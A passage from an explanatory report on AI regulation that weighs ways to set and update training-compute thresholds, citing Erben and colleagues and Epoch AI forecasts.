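A law could avoid repeated decisions about the threshold by tying it to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues give the example of one tenth of that run's compute, which would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations based on the estimate for Grok-3. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that this would keep the number of covered models manageable. In its median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with a cumulative total of 235 models above 10^26 operations.

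But a developer could not work out such a threshold from its own records, because it would depend on a competitor's figure, which may be secret or, like many of Epoch AI's estimates, wrong by a factor of two. The company with the largest run could also influence its rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose its compute. The formula would not account for better algorithms either, so it would not help with the cheaper model in the FRONTIER Act example.

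Regular reviews are more predictable, but developers could time their training runs around them. Erben and colleagues also consider continuous assessment by a scientific panel or specialist office, which could respond faster but would need many expert staff and leave developers less sure of what to expect. They suggest that regulators reduce this uncertainty by publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds, based on how fast training compute is growing.

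A legislature could give developers more certainty than a projection does by holding each model to the threshold in force when its training began. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations that started under a threshold of 10^26 would keep that threshold, and a lower threshold would apply only to later runs. The developer and the official would need to agree on the starting date, which is harder for a model built from older weights than for one trained from scratch.
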